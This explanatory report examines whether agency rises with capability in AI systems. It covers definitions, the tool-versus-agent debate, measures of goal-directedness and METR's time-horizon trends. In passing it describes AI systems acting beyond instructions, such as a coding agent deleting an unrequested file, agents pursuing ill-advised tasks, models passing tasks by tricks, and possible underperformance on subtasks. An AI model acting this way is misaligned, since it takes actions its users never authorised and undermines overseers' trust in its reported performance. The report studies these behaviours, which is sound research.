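# Does agency rise with capability in AI systems, and what would a frontier between the two look like?

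## What do "capability" and "agency" mean for an AI system?

An AI system's capability is the difficulty and variety of the tasks it can do well when someone assigns them. Agency, the pursuit of goals through one's own actions, is a much looser idea. People who call an AI system "agentic" may mean that it can work alone for hours, that it tries hard, or that it acts without waiting for an instruction. Capability has risen steeply in recent years, but whether agency has to rise with it is an open question. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, that researchers do not yet understand well whether intelligence requires agency or whether agency requires intelligence.

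Whether agency rises with capability matters for forecasting AI's effects on the world. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about systems that pursue goals, because deceiving people or gathering resources would help with many goals, including harmless-sounding ones. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) treats excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI system using unsafe means towards a longer-term end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, raises the simpler concern that people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm when an agent acts by itself. If agency comes with capability, so do these risks. Otherwise, people can have some of the benefits of capability without them, for instance from a system that designs a drug on request and then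 does nothing further.

### How developers build these systems

Most of the systems in this debate are built around a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model estimates what comes next in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to improve its estimates. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information and simply continues whatever text it receives. Pre-training scores each estimate only against existing text, so the estimate's effects in the world don't influence the score.

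Reinforcement learning, which comes later, rewards the model for good whole outputs. Sometimes people judge the outputs, and the model shifts towards the answers they prefer. In other cases a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Training then strengthens whatever steps led to a good result, which may include checking the work, backing out of a dead end or trying a fourth time after three failures. Such habits look much more like the pursuit of a goal than next-word prediction does. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, rank systems that learn from labelled examples as the least agentic, reinforcement learners as more so, and large models, which combine several methods, as the most agentic so far. They compared a description of each method with four conditions (interactivity, autonomy, adaptability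 and having goals), so the ranking is a reasoned classification rather than a measurement.

A trained model only turns an input into an output. To make it useful, developers put it inside a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. The scaffold is the part of the system that lets a model act. It gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory of what it has done so far, and repeated turns, so that the result of one step feeds into the next. The same model can answer a single question in one system and run a project in another. When a company announces that its product has become more agentic, the change may be in the model's training, the scaffold, or both.

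### Capability and five senses of agency

Capability has two parts, the difficulty and the variety of the tasks a system can do, and a system can do very well on one and badly on the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls present general-purpose systems "jagged" because they excel on hard benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks, a pattern no single number can capture. "More capable" still has a clear enough meaning when a new system does nearly everything its predecessor did and a good deal more. The proviso "when someone sets it to do them" matters because capability is about what a system could do, not what it does when nobody directs it.

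*Task autonomy* is the ability to finish long tasks without human help once someone has said what to do. It is the closest of the five senses to capability, because finishing a long task is itself something a system can do well or badly. Anyone who finds the two rising together therefore has to rule out having measured the same thing twice. A coding agent exercises a lot of task autonomy when it takes a bug report, reads the program, edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that systems combining several agents already operate for hours on their own. A chatbot that answers one question about organic chemistry may use the same model and draw on as much knowledge, but it exercises hardly any task autonomy because its work ends with the reply.

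*Goal-directedness* is how fully a system uses its abilities towards a given goal. Everitt and colleagues define it this way to separate effort from skill. Most of the models they tested could estimate the height of a block reasonably well from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower, so they were not fully using an ability they had. Because the definition compares a system only with its own best performance, a weak system can score as high as a strong one. A very narrow system can also score high. A Go program puts its entire search into winning and plays better than any human, but it can do nothing else. It may be more goal-directed than most chatbots, even though it can do fewer kinds of task than any of them.

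*Coherence* is how well one stable set of aims explains a system's behaviour across situations and over time. The Go program is coherent too, since the aim of winning explains how it plays every game. A chatbot can be highly goal-directed without being coherent in the same way. It may put its full ability into writing a legal brief and then into writing the opposing brief, and no single aim about the lawsuit explains both. Doing what the user asks could count as a single aim that explains both, so a judgement of coherence depends on which aims the observer counts.

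*Unrequested action* covers steps that nobody asked for or that exceed the system's instructions. For example, a coding agent asked to repair one function might also delete a file that looked unused. A clumsy agent can do this as easily as a skilled one. A search engine takes no unrequested actions. It receives a query, returns a ranked list and stops, although people rely on it for almost any subject. Goal-directedness alone is also a poor sign of danger, because a search engine runs its whole ranking procedure on every query and by that standard is as goal-directed as the Go program.

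*Granted autonomy* is the freedom to act that developers and users give a system, regardless of its abilities. A very strong model has almost none if it may only draft letters that a person reads, corrects and sends. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They grade it by the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy on their scale, however well it does on benchmarks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes something similar for organisations that deploy agents, with one scale for the autonomy an agent is technically capable of and another for the autonomy it may use. The first informs the second but does not determine it. For example,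 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval without changing the model.

Other writers define these terms differently, which makes papers hard to compare. Feng and colleagues use "agency" only for the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which shrinks when an agent has few tools. By their definitions, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), every definition of an AI agent includes autonomy in some form, but the field still has no standard way to measure how autonomous an agent is.

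### From "tool AI" to agent products

The idea of a powerful AI that does not act is older than today's language models. *Oracle AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle" for a superintelligent system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling such a system and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

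The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected an advanced AI to have a utility function, a numerical score for states of the world, and to act to maximize that score. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that ordinary software does not work this way. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver is free to ignore it.

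Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the execution wherever it can be separated from the calculation, and that an artificial general intelligence in "tool mode" would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. He distinguished this tool from the oracle in the Singularity Institute's discussions, which was an agent with a utility function that people try to keep in a box. He thought a tool would not need to be confined because it has no overarching goal. He leaned towards thinking that intelligence always involves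 these separable steps, but he was not highly confident.

The post became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page, and the institute's staff posted two replies. The argument has continued since. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outperform tools. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described general intelligence as a collection of services instead of a single goal-driven agent.

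The products that followed fit neither picture well. Broad ability reached the public in chatbots, which did little besides answer questions, and developers then built agents such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code around the same kind of model. Use of agents has grown fast. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Approval prompts partly preserve Karnofsky's separation of calculating from executing, since a system is close to a tool when the user checks every command and becomes an agent when the user turns the prompts off. But Karnofsky had in mind a calculation that people could inspect, as a list of options with their scores. A language model provides no such list, and researchers still understand the inner workings of these models poorly. The person approving a step sees only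 the step and whatever explanation the model has written, which may not match the computation that produced the step.

### Is agency in the system or in the description?

The term "agent" is widely used but has no agreed meaning, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) document in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes independence. Anthropic's definition emphasizes who directs the process. In an agent, the model decides its own steps and how it uses tools. Older definitions differ on more basic matters, such as whether an agent needs goals. According to Wissuchek and Zschech, Floridi and Sanders (2004) required interaction, autonomy and the ability to adapt, but not goals, while Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) included goals or norms among their conditions.

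Some scholars deny that machines are agents at all. The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies that an agent acts with forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines currently cannot do. None of the five senses above depends on who is right. For example, a coding agent can delete a file nobody told it to delete, whether or not it has intentions.

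Timaite and Castelle raise a deeper objection in *Agents without Agency* (2025), rejecting the assumption that agency is a quantity inside a system. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to each other and to machines in social life, and that the attribution changes with the observer and the setting. On that view, it makes no sense to speak of a model's "increasing agency". They add that such talk is convenient for companies, which can use it to shift the blame for harm from themselves to the model. The warning about blame is a good one, but the argument is a stronger case against measuring agency in general than against measuring its narrower senses, because two people may disagree about whether a program should be called an agent and still agree that it finished a job in three hours with no help.

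Abel and colleagues also hold that agency depends on the observer's choices, but they leave room for measuring it. Their four conditions for agency are that a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires prior commitments, which together they call a reference frame. Goals are the clearest example, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves just as it would if 20 degrees were its goal, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. To deny that the rock has a goal, we need a further principle. One candidate, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to speak of goals only when doing so helps us understand what the system does. On this view,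 agency is a way of describing systems that suits some better than others.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency depend on perspective, so it can no longer be an objective feature of anything. The paper instead looks at how a system processes information and reserves genuine agency for the highest of three classes of processing. The objection seems too strong, because speed also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists measure it without trouble once they specify the frame. The comparison is imperfect, though, since physics has exact rules for converting between frames, while Abel and colleagues concede that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a settled way to choose one.

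What an AI system can do depends on where its boundary is drawn. GPT-5 alone turns inputs into outputs and has no tools. ChatGPT includes the same model and the means to browse the web. If the boundary also includes the user, even a drafting assistant is part of a system that finishes long tasks without outside help.

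## How can agency be measured separately from capability?

Most published ways of scoring an AI agent count its successes. Lassiter and Bent collected the metrics in use for five dimensions of what they call "agenticness", including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. One standard navigation metric gives a point for reaching the destination, reduced if the agent took a longer route than necessary. Another, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for a misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool. Finding short routes and choosing the right tools are abilities, so a more capable system scores higher on both metrics. Plotting such scores against capability shows the two rising together because both measure ability. Time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can finish, have the same problem.

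A useful measure of agency must be able to stay flat or fall while capability rises. Most attempts at such a measure focus on goal-directedness.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's view of when to speak of goals into a calculation. They describe any system in two ways. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent has a goal and picks the actions that best serve it, apart from some share of mistakes. Each description gives a probability to the moves that the system actually made. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then yields

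P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of those moves averaged over the possible agents, and D is the same average over the possible devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each possible device followed a fixed rule that set its next move based on its previous move and whatever the triangle was facing, and there are about 10^14 such rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one that it was an agent.

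Somewhat inefficient behaviour can still be strong evidence of agency. A triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds favoured describing it as an agent by nearly 100,000 to one. Those odds were higher than for the perfect run, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would rarely have got there. The odds therefore measure how strongly the behaviour supports one description over the other, not the degree of agency, and a longer or harder journey can provide more support.

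Skill still matters a great deal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can choose strong moves just by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. It is still natural to describe it as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" predicts its moves well and is far shorter than a list of its internal weights. If the network had played badly, the short description would have predicted its moves badly, and its advantage over the list would have shrunk.

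MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a graded score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It begins with a candidate goal, written as a utility function U. For each level of success that a system could reach on U, they work out the most random behaviour that reaches exactly that level, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond how well it does. This produces a family of predictions, one for each degree of skill. They then take the prediction that best matches the system's real behaviour and compare its accuracy with blind guessing:

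MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's behaviour, m is a member of the family of predictions, d is the action the system takes when it observes x, and n is the number of actions available to it. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E averages over the situations its behaviour leads it into.

The running example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. A mouse that goes to the cheese every time scores log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the formula gives a high score to any behaviour too systematic to be an accident.

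MEG's formula allows for imperfect systems, but it doesn't separate trying from succeeding. A mouse that badly wants the cheese but has a poor nose might always go where it smells cheese and be right 60% of the time. It would score 0.02. A half-interested mouse with an excellent nose that wanders the wrong way one time in five would score 0.19. The same problem arises in chess. A beginner who desperately wants to win plays many moves that we wouldn't predict from that goal, while a grandmaster who is barely paying attention plays few. MEG can fit the beginner with a prediction for a low level of skill, but that prediction is close to guessing, so the score is still low.

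MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and gusts of wind. As they mixed more random moves into the agent's behaviour, its MEG fell towards zero. Its MEG for the official goal also fell when they made that goal easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. Two systems with the same MEG on different tasks may therefore have little in common.

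An observer who knew exactly what a system can perceive could correct for some of this. If the model of the poor-nosed mouse includes what it smells, the mouse behaves perfectly given that smell and scores the full 0.69. Nobody has a full list of what a language model can perceive, remember and work out. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the MEG paper, next worked with other colleagues on a way to estimate a model's abilities by testing each one separately.

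### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt and colleagues turn their definition of goal-directedness into a ratio:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of abilities − random return)

The return is whatever the task rewards, such as the height of a tower. Suppose random stacking gives a 15 cm tower, and a model that could build an 18 cm tower at full capability builds a 17 cm one. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67. A weaker model that could build only a 16 cm tower, and does, scores 1. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated what the model can do.

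Nobody can directly observe how well a model would do if it made full use of its abilities, so the researchers estimate this from subtasks. In the simplest task, Information Gathering, a model has three, four or five blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, but the model does not know their heights. It may measure a block as often as it likes, and each reading has a random error of around 10%, so a good estimate takes several readings. In a separate subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its error. They then simulate a model that measures blocks with the same accuracy in the tower task. The simulation adds an error from the subtask to each block's true height, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and records the true height of their tower. The average over 10,000 simulations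 is the estimated return with full use of abilities. The random return is calculated by picking two blocks at random.

The other three tasks work the same way but have more parts. Cognitive Effort gives the model the block heights and asks it to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. Its subtasks test how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it can evaluate one, and whether it can pick the best. In Plan and Execute, the model must also build its chosen towers move by move. There is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chose, and a 20% chance that a distracting Wikipedia passage appears. In the Combined task, the model must do all this without being told the heights.

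The eight models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and subtask with 30 random seeds in March and April 2025.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially where they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating was one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, didn't take them, and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and the margin of error was too wide to be sure that they fell short.

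The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With some exceptions among the Gemini models, that order also broadly matched two simpler signs of persistence, which were whether a model rebuilt a fallen tower and how many measurements it took before settling on a height. Encouragement made only a modest difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its subtask results predicted.

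Goal-directedness did not closely follow ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement they were given. When they also had to plan the arrangement, they did no better than the other models, so their goal-directedness was lower. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built as well within the larger task as they did in isolation, and both scored very high on goal-directedness. This is the best evidence so far that one can measure the two separately. It is weaker evidence that they are unrelated, because eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. The two top scorers were the newest Google and Anthropic models in the group, as one would expect if goal-directedness were rising with each generation, but GPT-4o, the newest from OpenAI, does not fit that pattern.

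Recent models also score close to the maximum on the test. *GDM paper*, a short critique on the forum site GreaterWrong, reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4. It concludes that the measure cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed until someone finds tasks on which current models are not goal-directed. The critique adds that the method works only where a task splits cleanly into parts and the results on the parts predict the result on the whole, which is true of few real jobs.

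Everitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits. All the tasks come from one toy world of blocks. They tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but excluded them because these models often invented the environment's replies. The eight remaining models are now several generations old. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. If a company has trained its model to keep answers short, a model that skips measurements may be pursuing that goal. The method also assumes that models perform at full capability on the subtasks. If a model underperforms there too, the method will underestimate its capability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

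### Unwilling, or unable to combine skills?

Another possible explanation for the shortfall is that the model can do each part of a task but lacks the ability to put the parts together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how language-model agents fail, reports that agents often fail a whole task even when they make most individual tool calls correctly or meet most of the separate constraints on a plan. *STaD* (2026) reports from tests of small models that performance on isolated skills systematically overestimates how well a model reasons when it must combine those skills.

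*EVM-QuestBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for blockchain transactions, using 62 single-action tasks and 45 multi-step tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did reasonably well on the single-action tasks but passed only 13 of the multi-step ones, while the top models passed between 33 and 41. The paper attributes this to missing capabilities, such as keeping track of how one step depends on another. Applying Everitt and colleagues' ratio to the same results could make Haiku 4.5 look as if it wasn't trying.

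Lack of effort is the better explanation for the missing measurements. Taking a second reading only requires repeating the same command, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should take one. Everitt and colleagues also checked whether the models were losing track in a long conversation. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, and the results were generally better than when the models faced the whole task at once. The low scores of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on Plan and Execute are harder to interpret, because remembering a plan while carrying it out may be a separate ability. If it is, and if it improves as models become more capable, GD will rise with capability for that reason alone, and agency will again be hard to measure separately.

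### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the blocks experiment on later models, but several experiments have used related ideas, and one of them scores trying and succeeding separately. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gave computer-operating agents tasks they should have questioned rather than pursued, such as creating a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space that serves as extra memory). It recorded both whether an agent tried to do the task and whether it succeeded. On average, the agents tried 80.8% of the time. Two of the weaker agents tried 84.4% and 88.8% of the time but often failed to finish, so a test that counted only completed actions would have made them look more cautious than they were. Models specially trained for computer use tried less often than general-purpose models did. OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview tried in 73.3% of cases. Training on a kind of task can apparently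 go along with less heedless pursuit of it, although the study measures only misguided pursuit of goals, which is just one part of goal-directedness.

Persistence also varies between strong models. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models worked towards a goal while alternatives, some of them better, came up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed goals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. By the paper's measure of attachment to the current goal, GPT-5 was more persistent than people (4.55 against 3.17) and Gemini 2.5 Pro was less so (2.49). Qwen3 32B, a weaker model, scored slightly above Gemini at 2.67. The differences between the three leading models of 2025 suggest that persistence is not just a by-product of capability. Persistence is not the same as goal-directedness, however, since a system can keep pursuing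 an inferior goal without working hard at it.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to find out what a model perceived as it pursued a goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a full text view of grids of various sizes and asked it to cross each one to a goal square. The share of its moves that were the best available fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Judged by behaviour alone, the model would seem less goal-directed on larger grids.

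The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read from the model's internal activity what the model represents at each position: a wall, an open square, the goal, or itself. About 70% of the squares in the resulting maps were correct. The researchers then checked whether each bad move would have been a good one if the map were true. On average, 57.9% would have been, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

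That figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, some bad ones will fit a faulty map by chance. The model's moves also matched the real grid slightly better than they matched the decoded map. And when the researchers altered the model's internal activity at a single layer, its choices did not change, so they could not show that the map was guiding the moves. Still, the approach directly addresses the confusion of agency with ability by judging a system against what it seems to believe.

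When the researchers in the same study put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, even though the prompt did not tell it to, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys are worth having in games. A measure of directedness towards the stated goal would record this only as a lower score, although the model may have been partly pursuing something else.

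### Rating scales

Two proposals from 2026 rate whole systems on several aspects of agency. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores seven dimensions from 0 to 5: cognitive autonomy, persistence over time, use of the environment, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. At level 1 a system only responds, at level 2 it follows rules or schedules, at level 3 it adapts to context, and at level 4 it acts from its own internal state. No system has reached level 5, where it would set and revise its own goals without outside support.

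Every dimension gets one score for when a user has engaged the system and another for when it is idle. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must pass what Presgraves calls the Idle-Gap Test. Take away every prompt, schedule and outside event, and see whether the system still does anything that comes from its internal state. The average scores for six systems were:

| System | Engaged | Idle |
|---|---|---|
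| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The scale mostly measures product design. The idle scores of Claude Code, Manus and Hermes come entirely from scheduled work, such as a nightly routine, which a developer can add or remove without changing the model. The scale does not measure capability, since ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro scores below Siri when engaged. In this report's terms, the engaged score mixes task autonomy with granted autonomy, and the upper levels of the idle score come close to unrequested action.

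Presgraves acknowledges not having validated the scale. All the ratings came from one person, who built the top-scoring system, Airi. Airi's scores are based on about eleven months of use, while the others are based on public documentation and observed product behaviour. Airi's software wakes on a timer, and Presgraves counts what it then does as self-directed because the timer does not determine the content. That distinction is disputable, and a rater who rejected it would lower the affected idle scores from 4 to 2.

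*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes the Functional Intentionality Test, which draws on the signs that courts and philosophers use to infer a person's intent. The test scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (meaning self-initiated action), commitment over time and coherence, then averages the scores with equal weight. The average places the system in one of five levels, which are meant to guide how closely people supervise it. An average of 3.0, for example, puts a system in the fourth level.

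Averaging hides distinctions that matter for relating agency to capability. A system that never starts anything by itself but gets full marks for everything else averages 3.2, and so does a system that gets a zero for foresight and full marks for everything else, including volition. Foresight is also largely an ability, so the score should rise with capability even if nothing else changes. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as a proposal, not a validated benchmark. They apply it only to an imaginary system that drafts contracts, which they place at about 3.0. Neither scale can yet provide evidence of a trend across model generations, though the Idle-Gap Test is a good idea that other researchers could use without the rest of the scale.

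### Does the score depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model. Part of their argument concerns how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, relief from hunger, or something to eat tomorrow. Its behavior fits all of these goals, and one can always add a condition to make another that also fits.

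They also point out that the usual models contain a single agent in a world that does not react to it. If two mice share the grid, one may see the other walk away from the cheese. To know what to do, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other faces the same problem. An observer who wants to measure either mouse's goal-directedness must model what each believes about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. The same difficulty arises in measuring AI agents that negotiate with people or other agents.

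The researchers who built these measures had already conceded part of this. Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge. MacDermott and colleagues note that if a system's own actions can count as its goal, any system that behaves predictably is fully goal-directed towards them, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would mean little. They also warn that a system may appear to have no goal because nobody measured the one it was pursuing.

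The objection has less force when the experimenter sets the goal. In the blocks tasks, the prompt specifies what to build and the score is a height in centimetres, which leaves little room to dispute what counts as success. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle some of their puzzle cases, because it measures what a system can do before judging what it did. They are more doubtful about looking inside a model, since a researcher who trains a probe to detect goals must first decide which systems have them. Arghal and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their probes decode a map of the grid, and the goal comes from the prompt.

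Finding out whether agency rises with capability requires comparing models, and even fairly arbitrary measurement choices can allow this if they are the same for every model. The comparison would be unreliable if the ranking changed when the observer described the goal slightly differently. That could happen even in the block tasks. A model that measures each block once is doing too little if the goal is the tallest possible tower, but is being sensible if the goal is a tall tower built with little effort. The ranking was stable across four tasks, which is some reassurance, although all four used the same blocks and similar instructions. Researchers could test whether the ranking depends on the goal's description by varying the goal and checking whether the order of the models holds. They cannot run this test on the goals that worry safety researchers most, which are those that a model has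 picked up in training and that no prompt states, because the observer has to guess such a goal before measuring anything.

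## Does the ability to work alone rise with general capability?

Researchers have measured task autonomy, the ability to finish long tasks without help, for longer than any other sense of agency. The main record comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. By its measure, the length of task that the best models can finish has grown from seconds to about a working week since 2019. It is hard to tell whether this growth reflects greater autonomy or general improvement, because longer tasks are usually also harder.

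### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To set the length of each task, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. Typically about four people try a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one, two and four hours give a task length of two hours. In the version that METR used until late 2026, 29% of the tasks had no valid timings, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

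An AI model then attempts the same tasks inside a scaffold, usually six times each, and a program marks every run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the model earned the pass by a trick. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects how good the model is overall, and β is how much each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one.

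METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is. People often mistake it for the length of time a model can keep working, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where every repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Such a task requires working alone in a way that a hard exam question does not.

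### From two seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2, from 2019, could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do tasks that take about 30 seconds. The later estimates in this table come from Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
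|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

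Growth has sped up. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. On the enlarged test, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the difference from earlier figures comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling times for a mostly overlapping group of models were 165 and 109 days.

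The intervals at the bottom of the table are wide because Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left to test the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the model's estimate to eight hours or to 20. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take them eight hours or more. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

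METR responded on 20 November 2026 with a new set of tasks, many of them longer and more open-ended. In its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A week is near the top of what Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, had thought likely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. However, the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier ones because METR estimated most of the human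 times for the new tasks rather than measuring them.

Models did worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR's staff rated the test designs of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend yet.

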